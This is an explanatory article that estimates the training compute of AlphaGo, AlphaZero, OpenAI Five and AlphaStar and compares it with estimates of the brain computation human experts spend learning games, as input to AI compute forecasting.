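# Training compute of game-playing AI compared with the brain computation of human learners

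## What is being compared, and why

Between 2015 and 2019, two AI companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, built programs that played Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess), Dota 2 and StarCraft II at or near the level of the best human players. Each program acquired its skill in a training run, a long computation whose arithmetic operations engineers can count. A human expert becomes skilled through years of processing in the brain, which can be roughly estimated in the same unit. Dividing the program's number of operations by the human's gives a ratio.

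The ratio is mostly of interest outside games. People who try to forecast how much compute it will take to train much more capable AI would like a measured comparison of the computation machines and people use to learn the same task. Games are among the few areas where both have reached a similar level at the same task, as measured by a clear score.

### Counting computation

The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures a total amount of computation, like litres of water. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip (or, by analogy, a brain) works, like litres per second. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many authors write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the rate.

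Training runs are so large that researchers often measure them in petaFLOP/s-days, the computation a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces OpenAI's comparison of the unit with the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a duration.

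Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a system, including the FLOP used to generate its own training games. It excludes the computation the trained system uses in matches, and usually also excludes earlier failed experiments.

### How a machine learns a game

A neural network is a very large formula. It combines input numbers, such as the positions of the stones on a Go board, with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to produce output numbers, such as a probability for each possible move. Training is the search for parameter values that give good outputs. It usually starts from random values and repeats one cycle many times. The computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass), measures how far the output is from a target, and works back through the network to find which way each parameter should move to reduce the error (the backward pass). It then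 adjusts each parameter slightly in that direction. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of how training runs had grown, uses the rule of thumb that the two passes together take three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

In supervised learning, the targets come from records. The network sees a position from an expert's game, and training pushes it towards the move the expert chose. In reinforcement learning, the program instead acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In Go, the program receives a single reward at the end of the game, for winning or losing (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). In self-play, the program plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and only the available compute limits the number of games.

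The remaining component is tree search, a method of looking ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classic design of a chess program as two functions, one that simulates lines of play and one that scores the positions at the end of them. The traditional method considers every move. This is much harder in Go, where a player has around 250 legal moves, than in chess, where a player has about 35. Monte Carlo tree search, which transformed computer Go from 2006, samples promising lines instead.

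AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, shows how the pieces fit together. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out a loop with four steps:

1. The network takes a position and returns a probability *p* for each move, along with a forecast *v* of who will win.
2. Before every move the program simulates 1,600 lines of play. At each branch it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average forecast from earlier simulations that went through that move. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's initial probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far, so U favours plausible moves that the search has neglected. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the program updates the averages along the path.
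3. The visit counts become a new set of move probabilities, *π*, and the program draws its move from these.
4. The game ends with a result *z*, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the parameters *θ* to reduce the quantity (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term in that expression is large when the network's predicted result is far from the actual one. The second shrinks as the network's probabilities approach those of the search, and the third penalises large parameter values. The loop works because search usually finds stronger moves than the network would pick on its own. Training makes the network more likely to pick those moves, so the next round of search starts from a better network.

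Search makes the program much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time, the final AlphaGo Zero network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Search also takes a lot of computation. At 1,600 simulations a move, generating training examples from one 150-move game takes about 240,000 evaluations of the network. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used 5,000 chips to generate games through self-play and only 64 (of a newer type) to adjust the network. A count that left out self-play would therefore miss most of the computation.

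### The systems

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a top professional at Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported its 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then generalised the method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100-game matches against the leading engine in each, in which AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish at chess and eight to Elmo at shogi. At Go, it beat the three-day AlphaGo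 Zero by 60 games to 40.

The evidence that these two programs were superhuman comes from matches against other programs. Both went well past the human level before training stopped. After 36 hours, halfway through its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. A comparison with human learning therefore depends on whether one counts the computation for the whole run or only what was needed to reach expert strength.

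OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map and each team can see only part of it. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system could handle only 17 of the game's 117 playable characters and that a few items were not allowed.

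AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and command an army in real time. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind announced that the system had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. That version could see all visible parts of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera around. A later version played through a camera, with limits on its speed. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) placed it above 99.8% of ranked human players. This is expert play, but a weaker result than beating a world champion.

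The systems did not all learn in the same way:

| System | Human games in training | Tree search | What earned a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Winning |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | Winning |
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Winning, with a draw worth half-way between a win and a loss |
| OpenAI Five | No | No | Winning, plus gathering resources and other intermediate signals |
| AlphaStar | Yes | No | Winning, plus (in part of training) following human strategies |

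Some of these differences put human knowledge into the machine while adding almost no FLOP. OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions in a Dota 2 game, so a single reward at the end gives little guidance about which of them mattered. The team used its knowledge of the game to write intermediate rewards, which Berner and colleagues judged important for successful training. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, and its training compute does not include the years people spent working out the strategies in those games. It then trained against a league of its past and present versions, because plain self-play can cycle between strategies when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

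### The formula

The comparison comes down to one division:

**compute ratio = machine training FLOP ÷ (brain compute rate × seconds of human learning)**

A ratio of 100 means that the machine's training took a hundred times as much computation as the human's learning.

The numerator, the AI's training compute, is a count of operations or an estimate of one. The denominator, the human learner's brain computation, is much less certain. Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so the brain compute rate is defined as the FLOP/s a computer would need to match what a brain does. A reasonable central figure is 10^15 FLOP/s, but the true value could plausibly be a hundred times lower or higher (10^13 to 10^17).

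Some estimates are much larger. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, cites a collection of estimates with a median of 10^18 FLOP/s and a maximum of 10^25. The high ones estimate the computation needed to simulate the brain's biology, in the extreme case down to its chemistry. Carey assumes that a brain uses less computation than a simulation of it would, and the lower quantity is the relevant one for comparing skill.

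An invented example shows how much the comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's computing rate. Suppose that a program trained for 1,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP, and that a person reached the same standard after 10,000 hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 seconds. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the person's learning took 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the ratio of the program's computation to the person's is 2.4. At 10^13 FLOP/s the ratio is 240, and at 10^17 it is 0.024. The program could therefore have used far more computation than the person or far less, so a ratio quoted without its range means very little.

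For both the machine and the person, total computation is the amount of play times the computation per hour of play. The compute ratio therefore equals the experience ratio (how much more the machine played) times the ratio of computation per hour. A program can play thousands of times more than any human and still have a modest compute ratio if its network is small compared with a brain. People who say that machines learn far less efficiently than humans often mean the experience ratio, which can be very different from the compute ratio.

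Even an exact figure for the brain's computation would leave some choices about what to count. The formula counts the player's whole brain during practice, although much of it is used for breathing, posture and vision. It leaves out what the player knew before the first lesson and what evolution built in. In Dota 2, copies of one network controlled all five characters, while OG needed five separately trained people. Using one brain or five in the denominator is a matter of judgement, and it changes the ratio by a factor of five.

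### Why anyone computes it

Progress in AI depends on algorithms, data and compute, but only compute is easy to measure, as OpenAI observed. That makes it attractive to forecasters. If they knew how much training compute an ability required, they could try to estimate when someone would be able to afford it.

Forecasters care most about transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the economy comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows in advance how much compute will be needed to train it. An influential method for estimating this comes from a 2020 draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, summarised by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The report treats the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. One of its hypotheses, the lifetime anchor, bases the estimate on the computation a brain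 performs from birth to age 32. That is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the total is around 10^24 FLOP.

Taken at face value, this assumes that engineers can build learning systems as efficient as people. Carey says that enough computation to run a brain through childhood would produce adult intelligence only "given an equally efficient algorithm", similar built-in knowledge and similar data. Human-designed learning may well fall short on all three. Epoch AI notes that in other fields, human technology tends to compare poorly with nature's versions.

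The compute ratio is an attempt to measure the shortfall. If human-designed learning reliably needs *k* times the computation that a brain needs, then a first guess at the training compute of transformative AI is *k* × 10^24 FLOP, and games are one place to estimate *k*. This guess depends on *k* being similar across tasks. Go and StarCraft II differ in length, in how much information they hide from players and in how much human help the programs had. Similar ratios across such different games would be some reason to apply *k* beyond games. Ratios that differ by factors of thousands would suggest that *k* mostly reflects the particular game and method.

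People were comparing game-playing machines with brains before any of these systems existed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, whose function is unusually well understood. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, equivalent to 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips doing the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain.

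Moravec took this as support for the retina-based estimate, arguing that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. This support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and 1/30 is the value that makes the two figures agree. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) adds that hardly anyone else could reach that efficiency.

Moravec compared processing speeds during play, and neither of his figures includes time spent learning. A training figure would hardly have made sense for Deep Blue. According to Silver and colleagues, chess engines of its kind evaluated positions using features that human grandmasters had handcrafted, so people had already done most of the learning.

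Moravec anticipated this distinction in the same 1998 article, predicting that large computers "at the factory" would do the training and that manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller machines. The two sides of the compute ratio differ in this respect, because a company pays for a training run once, however many copies it makes, while every new human player has to start from the beginning.

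## How much computation the game-playing systems used in training

Estimates of training compute, the numerator of the ratio, differ by a factor of several hundred for a single program in the worst case, mainly because people count different computation as part of the training run. Training compute should still be easier to estimate than the brain computation of human learners, because each run took place on machines that a company paid for, and DeepMind and OpenAI published most of the relevant details.

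### Two ways to estimate training compute

An operation count is the number of additions and multiplications in one forward pass of the network, multiplied by three to include the backward pass, and then by the number of examples the network trained on. If the program generated its own games, the count also includes the forward passes it made while playing them.

A hardware estimate starts from the machines:

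**training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that a training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs, the graphics chips on which most researchers train networks. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

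OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, ran for about five and a half days, which at 33% utilisation comes to 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days. Counting operations gave 0.0054. For a later system that searched automatically for good network designs, the hardware estimate was 31 petaFLOP/s-days and the operation count was 22. Both pairs of estimates agree within OpenAI's target of a factor of two to three. Both groups prefer the operation count when a paper gives enough detail, since utilisation is usually a guess.

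Some disagreements come from how operations are counted. Networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and chips often do this in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that some software counts that instruction as one FLOP, while chip makers usually count it as two. Mixing the conventions produces an error of a factor of two.

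Numerical precision raises a similar problem. The first-generation TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's AI chips) that generated AlphaZero's training games used 8-bit integers, so they performed no floating-point operations. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) counts every addition or multiplication equally, whatever the precision, and notes that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer. The figures below use the same rule, so a multiplication and an addition count as two operations.

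### AlphaZero, counted both ways

AlphaZero is a good test case because Silver and colleagues published the hardware and the number of games used in training. They used 5,000 first-generation TPUs for self-play and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the network. They trained a separate copy for each board game. The Go copy trained for 34 hours and played 21 million games against itself, simulating 800 lines of play before each move.

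The operation count goes as follows:

1. The network has 20 blocks, each containing two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer recalculates every point on the board from the 3 × 3 patch around it. Taking the usual figure of 256 numbers stored for each point, one layer needs 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 multiplications and as many additions, or about 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP.
2. Forty such layers make a forward pass of about 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP. The remaining parts of the network add very little.
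3. Playing the games took 21 million games × 150 moves × 800 evaluations × 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP, or about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP.
4. Adjusting the network took 700,000 updates × 4,096 positions × 3 × 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP, or about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

Self-play therefore accounts for more than 99% of the total, which is about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The hardware estimate uses a first-generation TPU's peak of 9.2 × 10^13 operations per second. Multiplying that peak by 5,000 chips, 122,400 seconds and 33% gives 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Including the 64 newer chips barely changes the total.

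The two results differ by a factor of 2.3. Utilisation could explain the whole difference, since the operation count would be right if the chips had run at about three-quarters of their peak speed. That is high for GPUs, but the first-generation TPU was designed to run networks that were already trained, which is what self-play requires. A separate check supports the published figures. AlphaZero took 0.2 seconds over each training move, so 5,000 chips handling one move each would have made about 3.1 billion moves in 34 hours. That is 146 moves for each of the 21 million games, close to the normal length of a game of Go. A reasonable range for the run is 2–4 × 10^22 FLOP.

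The same method gives 0.5–1 × 10^22 FLOP for chess and 0.7–0.8 × 10^22 FLOP for shogi. The chess run produced 44 million games in nine hours, and the shogi run produced 24 million in twelve hours. Chess training took less computation than Go training, despite producing twice as many games, because the computation in each layer is proportional to the size of the board, and a chessboard has 64 squares while a Go board has 361 points.

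AlphaZero became an expert before the end of each of these runs. At Go, it took 8 of the 34 hours, or roughly 0.4–1 × 10^22 FLOP and 5 million games, to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It passed Stockfish at chess after four hours and Elmo at shogi in under two. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero must have passed the best human chess players even earlier.

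### The case of the missing self-play

Epoch AI's published table of notable training runs lists AlphaZero with 5,064 chips and 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP of training compute. These figures are inconsistent, because at 33% utilisation the 5,000 self-play chips would have performed that many operations in about twelve minutes.

The compute entry does match the computation used to adjust the network, which the operation count above put at 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP. A hardware estimate for the 64 newer chips alone gives 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, based on 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per chip and 33% utilisation over 34 hours.

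The entry for AlphaGo Zero gives more precise evidence that the table leaves out self-play. In the longer of its two runs, DeepMind trained a 40-block network with 3.1 million updates of 2,048 positions each. A forward pass through a network of that size takes about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Counting three forward passes' worth of computation for each position gives 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, exactly the figure in the table. The table evidently omits self-play for both programs, even though its chip count for AlphaZero includes the self-play hardware.

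With self-play included, AlphaZero's Go run used between 170 and 390 times the compute listed in the table. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence, and even the loosest label, "speculative", allows for an error of only a factor of 31 either way, so the gap is much too large to be ordinary estimation error. It also puts the systems in the wrong order. The table gives the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol 17 times the training compute of AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's run was at least ten times larger than that version's.

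A comparison with people should count the computation used to generate training examples as well as the computation used to update the network. A human player's brain is working during every practice game, and the human side of the ratio includes all of that time. Counting only the updates can be reasonable when comparing a network that generates its own examples with one that learns from human games, since the second network uses no computation to produce its examples.

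### AlphaGo

AlphaGo had two main networks, a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that predicted the winner. The policy network first learned to predict human moves from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games between strong players. It then improved through reinforcement learning on 1.28 million self-play games, played in 10,000 batches of 128, which took 50 GPUs one day, according to the training details Carey quotes. The value network learned from one position in each of a further 30 million self-play games, according to DeepMind's 2016 paper.

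Carey suggests that AlphaGo needed about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero. That comparison is fair only if AlphaGo's human games are counted without its self-play games. If self-play counts as experience for AlphaGo Zero, it should also count for AlphaGo, which brings AlphaGo's total to about 31 million games, more than in either AlphaGo Zero run.

These games took little computation, however. The policy network played them without tree search, so each move needed one forward pass instead of hundreds. Epoch AI estimates that the version that beat Fan Hui took 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP to train. If this estimate omits self-play, the omission should matter much less than it does for AlphaZero, because the games used no search. The total is also plausible given the hardware of the time. OpenAI describes the large experiments of 2014 to 2016 as using GPUs with peaks of 5 to 10 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At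 33% utilisation, 50 such GPUs would need about four to eight weeks to perform 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, five times as much as the earlier version. This is the least certain estimate for any of the Go programs, because Silver and colleagues say only that training took several months and used a similar approach.

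### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

DeepMind carried out two training runs of AlphaGo Zero, and one used about twelve times as much computation as the other. Writers often refer to "AlphaGo Zero" as though there were only one run.

The shorter run lasted three days, used a 20-block network and generated 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. Self-play took 4.9 million games × 150 moves × 1,600 simulations × 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. After 36 hours, when the system overtook the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, it had played about 2.5 million games and used about 1 × 10^22 FLOP.

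For the longer run, DeepMind started again from random play with a network twice as deep. Over 40 days the program played 29 million games against itself, about six times as many as in the shorter run. Assuming the same number of simulations per move, self-play took about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master was an intermediate version that had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals.

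The best-known figure for AlphaGo Zero is 1,860 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which Carey gives in discussing OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI did not publish the calculation behind it, but the figure must cover the 40-day run with self-play included, because no other operation count is close. The count for that run is about 2,700 petaFLOP/s-days, or about one and a half times OpenAI's figure. The three-day run comes to only about 230 petaFLOP/s-days, and the updates of the 40-day run, without self-play, to about 7.5.

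The 1,860 figure is about 16 times the compute the shorter run had used after 36 hours, so it greatly overstates the compute required for expert play.

DeepMind did not say how many chips played the training games in AlphaGo Zero's shorter run, so cost estimates rely on hardware assumptions that can easily be wrong. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates the hardware from the number of games, the 0.4 seconds spent on each move and an average of 211 moves a game. It arrives at 1,595 machines, which it takes to be 6,380 TPUs, and estimates that renting them from Google would cost about $3 million.

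AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs per machine in its matches, but it more likely used one in training. AlphaZero ran its simulations at the same speed, 4,000 per second, with a network of the same size, and its published totals make sense only if a single chip handled each search. With four chips per search, 5,000 chips could have produced games of only about 36 moves. If AlphaGo Zero trained in the same way, it needed about 1,600 TPUs, and the rental price falls to roughly $750,000. Assuming 211 moves per game instead of 150 raises the operation count for the three-day run from 2 × 10^22 to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

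### OpenAI Five

OpenAI calculated its own total for the compute used to train OpenAI Five. Because the network grew from 43 million to about 159 million parameters during training and the number of GPUs also changed, Berner and colleagues divided the run into segments. For each segment, they multiplied the number of updates by the number of GPUs and by the FLOP each GPU performed per update. The total was 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, by the day of the match against Team OG, and 820 petaFLOP/s-days when OpenAI ended training nine days later.

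This figure covers only the GPUs that adjusted the network and excludes the generation of games. There were up to 1,536 of these GPUs, and they accounted for about 30% of the cost of the run. A similar number of GPUs chose the moves in the self-play games and accounted for another 30%. Ordinary processors running Dota 2 itself accounted for 30% as well, and various overheads made up the last 10%.

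The computation missing for self-play is a much smaller share of the total for OpenAI Five than for AlphaZero, because OpenAI Five did not search. It made one forward pass for each decision, and the team aimed to train on each piece of game data about once. Training takes three times the computation of a forward pass, so choosing the moves should add about a third to the published total, raising it to around 1,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 9 × 10^22 FLOP. If the GPUs choosing moves had been used as fully as those training the network, the published total would double to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is probably too high, because the GPUs choosing moves processed data in small batches, which tends to leave a GPU partly idle.

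OpenAI reported that the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by the time it beat OG, or roughly 500 million games at 45 minutes each. The network went through about 7 million updates, each using between 1 and 3 million time steps of 0.133 seconds. This gives between 30,000 and 90,000 years of play, which is consistent with the reported figure. The 45,000 years measures the duration of the games, and would be five times larger if it counted each of a team's five characters separately.

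The 770 figure also relies on a simplified history of the training run. Training took 180 days spread over ten months, during which OpenAI kept changing the program and Valve, the game's developer, kept changing the game. The team transferred the trained network from one version to the next more than twenty times, using a process it called "surgery", and also restarted or undid parts of the run. Berner and colleagues advise taking the number "with a large grain of salt".

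OpenAI is more confident in its figure for a second run, called Rerun. After the match, it trained a new network from scratch using only the final version of the game and the code. This took two months and 150 ± 5 petaFLOP/s-days (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, again excluding the computation for self-play), and the new network won over 98% of its games against the old one. Much of the original computation therefore went into learning while the design was still changing, and whether to include that in a comparison with people is debatable. OpenAI used 770 petaFLOP/s-days to reach the milestone, but 150 is closer to what the skill itself required once the team knew what to build.

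### AlphaStar

AlphaStar's training compute can practically be estimated only from the hardware it used. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents (separate versions of the program) in parallel for 44 days, using 32 third-generation TPUs for each, or 384 in total. Three were the main agents, one for each of the game's races. The other nine were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

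The main uncertainty in AlphaStar's training compute is whether "TPU" means a single chip or one of Google's four-chip boards, because people used the word for both. A board had a peak of about 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 33% utilisation, the run took 2 × 10^23 FLOP if AlphaStar used 384 boards, or a quarter of that, 5 × 10^22, if it used 384 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 × 10^23 lies between the two.

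Counting every player in the league as a training agent causes a much larger error. Only 12 agents were in training at any one time, each on 32 TPUs. Training produced almost 900 distinct players, but most were frozen copies of earlier agents, which stayed in the league as opponents and no longer learned. Multiplying 32 TPUs by 900 instead of 12 overstates the total by a factor of 75.

The table below gives the figure for the whole AlphaStar league, though there is also a case for using one agent's. A person who beats AlphaStar at a particular race has beaten one main agent, whose own TPUs performed a twelfth of the total, or 0.4–1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. But that agent could not have become so strong without the others to play against, and the definition of training compute used here includes all the computation used to produce the system.

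AlphaStar's amount of play is also less certain than that of the other systems. The clearest figure is for the earlier version that beat TLO and MaNa. DeepMind, as quoted by bit-tech, said that it trained that version's league for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, and that each agent experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft II, which is about 10 million games at ten minutes each. If agents in the later league played at the same daily rate, each would have played about 600 years in 44 days, and the 12 together about 7,500. They may have played more, because they had twice as many TPUs.

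AlphaStar was better than 84% of ranked players after only imitating human games, before league training began. It reached the top 0.5% after 27 days in the league and about the top 0.15% after 44 days. The last 17 days used almost 40% of the league's compute but raised its rank only slightly, so an estimate of the compute needed for "expert play" could reasonably stop at either 27 or 44 days.

### What the totals leave out

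None of these figures includes the trial runs and failed attempts before the successful run, largely because the final run is much easier to measure, as Berner and colleagues note.

Carey roughly estimates that AlphaGo Zero's final training run cost DeepMind around $3 million, assuming that its internal costs were a tenth of Google's public prices, and that the whole project cost between $3 million and $10 million. On those figures, the experiments before the final run could have cost anything from almost nothing to a little over twice as much as the run itself. As a cross-check, he cites a statement by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, that the company developed AlphaGo Zero on hardware worth as much as $35 million. Other projects shared that hardware, so its value is only weak evidence of what AlphaGo Zero cost.

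Later programs also benefited from earlier work that is left out of every compute total. DeepMind tuned the settings of AlphaGo Zero's search with Bayesian optimisation, an automated way of choosing which settings to try next. AlphaZero then used the same settings for all three games, with one small adjustment for the number of legal moves. Its 34-hour Go run seems quick partly because DeepMind had already done the tuning for an earlier project.

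Adding the predecessors' own training compute would make less difference. Epoch AI gives 6 × 10^20 FLOP for OpenAI's 2017 bot for one-against-one Dota 2, which is under 1% of OpenAI Five's total. The two versions of AlphaGo together used about a tenth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, although the figure for the second version is uncertain.

Some computation would be hard to express in FLOP. Running Dota 2 took nearly a third of OpenAI Five's budget, but a game engine mostly does work other than the additions and multiplications that a FLOP count measures. Leaving the engine out of the comparison seems fair, because people practising a game also need a computer to run it, and nobody would add that computer's work to the computation in their brains.

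The totals in the table include self-play wherever the published details allow it. The last column gives the compute each system had used when it first beat a human champion or professional, overtook a program already at that level, or, in AlphaStar's case, reached Grandmaster rank.

| System and run | Hardware and time | Amount of play | Whole run (FLOP) | At the milestone (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
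| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 50 GPUs (one day for the reinforcement learning of the policy network) | 160,000 human games, about 31 million self-play games | 4 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^20 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Several months | Not published | 2 × 10^21, uncertain | 2 × 10^21, uncertain |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | Probably 1,100–1,600 TPUs for self-play, 3 days | 4.9 million games | 2–3 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^22, after 36 hours |
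| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 40 days | 29 million games | 1.6–2.4 × 10^23 | Passed well before the end |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,064 TPUs, 34 hours | 21 million games | 2–4 × 10^22 | 0.4–1 × 10^22, after 8 hours |
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,064 TPUs, 9 hours | 44 million games | 0.5–1 × 10^22 | 2–4 × 10^21, after 4 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 5,064 TPUs, 12 hours | 24 million games | 0.7–0.8 × 10^22 | About 1 × 10^21, in under 2 hours |
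| OpenAI Five | Up to 1,536 GPUs for updates and about as many for self-play, 180 days | About 45,000 years | 0.9–1.3 × 10^23 (updates alone: 7 × 10^22) | Nearly the whole run |
| AlphaStar, published version | 384 TPUs, 44 days | Perhaps 600 years per agent | 0.5–2 × 10^23 | Whole run |

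## How much computation human experts spend learning a game

The brain's compute rate is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, while plausible practice times vary by a factor of only about ten. The total computation a human expert spends learning a game also depends on what counts as learning. It could include the player's childhood, the training of students who were rejected, and the theory inherited from earlier players. The largest of these would raise the total more than a thousandfold.

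### What the brain compute rate measures

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for a grant-making foundation that wanted to forecast advanced AI. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

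He estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available to study is made of steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the same job as the steel, but a better design could use fewer. If computers could match the brain with less computation than he estimates, the figures for human learners would fall, and every ratio of machine to human computation would rise.

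### From synapses to FLOP/s

The method he trusts most counts the signals that pass between brain cells. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which take effect at junctions called synapses. The calculation has three steps:

1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
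3. Modelling the effect of one arriving spike takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, which assumed 10 or 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith based it mainly on the brain's energy supply. One study he cites found that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If the true average were 10, the top of his range would rise by a factor of ten.

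The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike assumes that a spike adds a fixed amount to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one addition. The actual effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds, which takes 40 FLOP to compute in one published model. The high figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves some room for details that nobody has identified yet.

A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. The computation this takes depends on how detailed the model is and how often it updates. Applying the simple on-off rule from artificial neural networks every 10 milliseconds takes about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A simplified neuron model that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s in total. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's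 membrane, takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is the same as for synapses, but this is weak confirmation because Carlsmith chose both ends of both ranges by judgement.

The 10^13 to 10^17 range for the brain's computation already includes learning. It therefore does not need to be tripled for practice, even though the backward pass triples the computation of a forward pass when a machine trains. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as for signalling, and thinks learning could take much less because many of the changes involved are slow. Energy use suggests a similar conclusion, since ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy and the rest is shared between learning and everything else. Carlsmith still lists learning among the largest uncertainties in his method because neuroscientists do not agree on how the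 brain learns.

### Why 10^15 is the central figure

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he puts the probability that it takes more than 10^21 at less than 10%. He finds the reasons for going below his range stronger than those for going above it. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's activity, so a computer may not need to model each one. The brain also evolved under tight limits on space and energy, and could not be redesigned from scratch.

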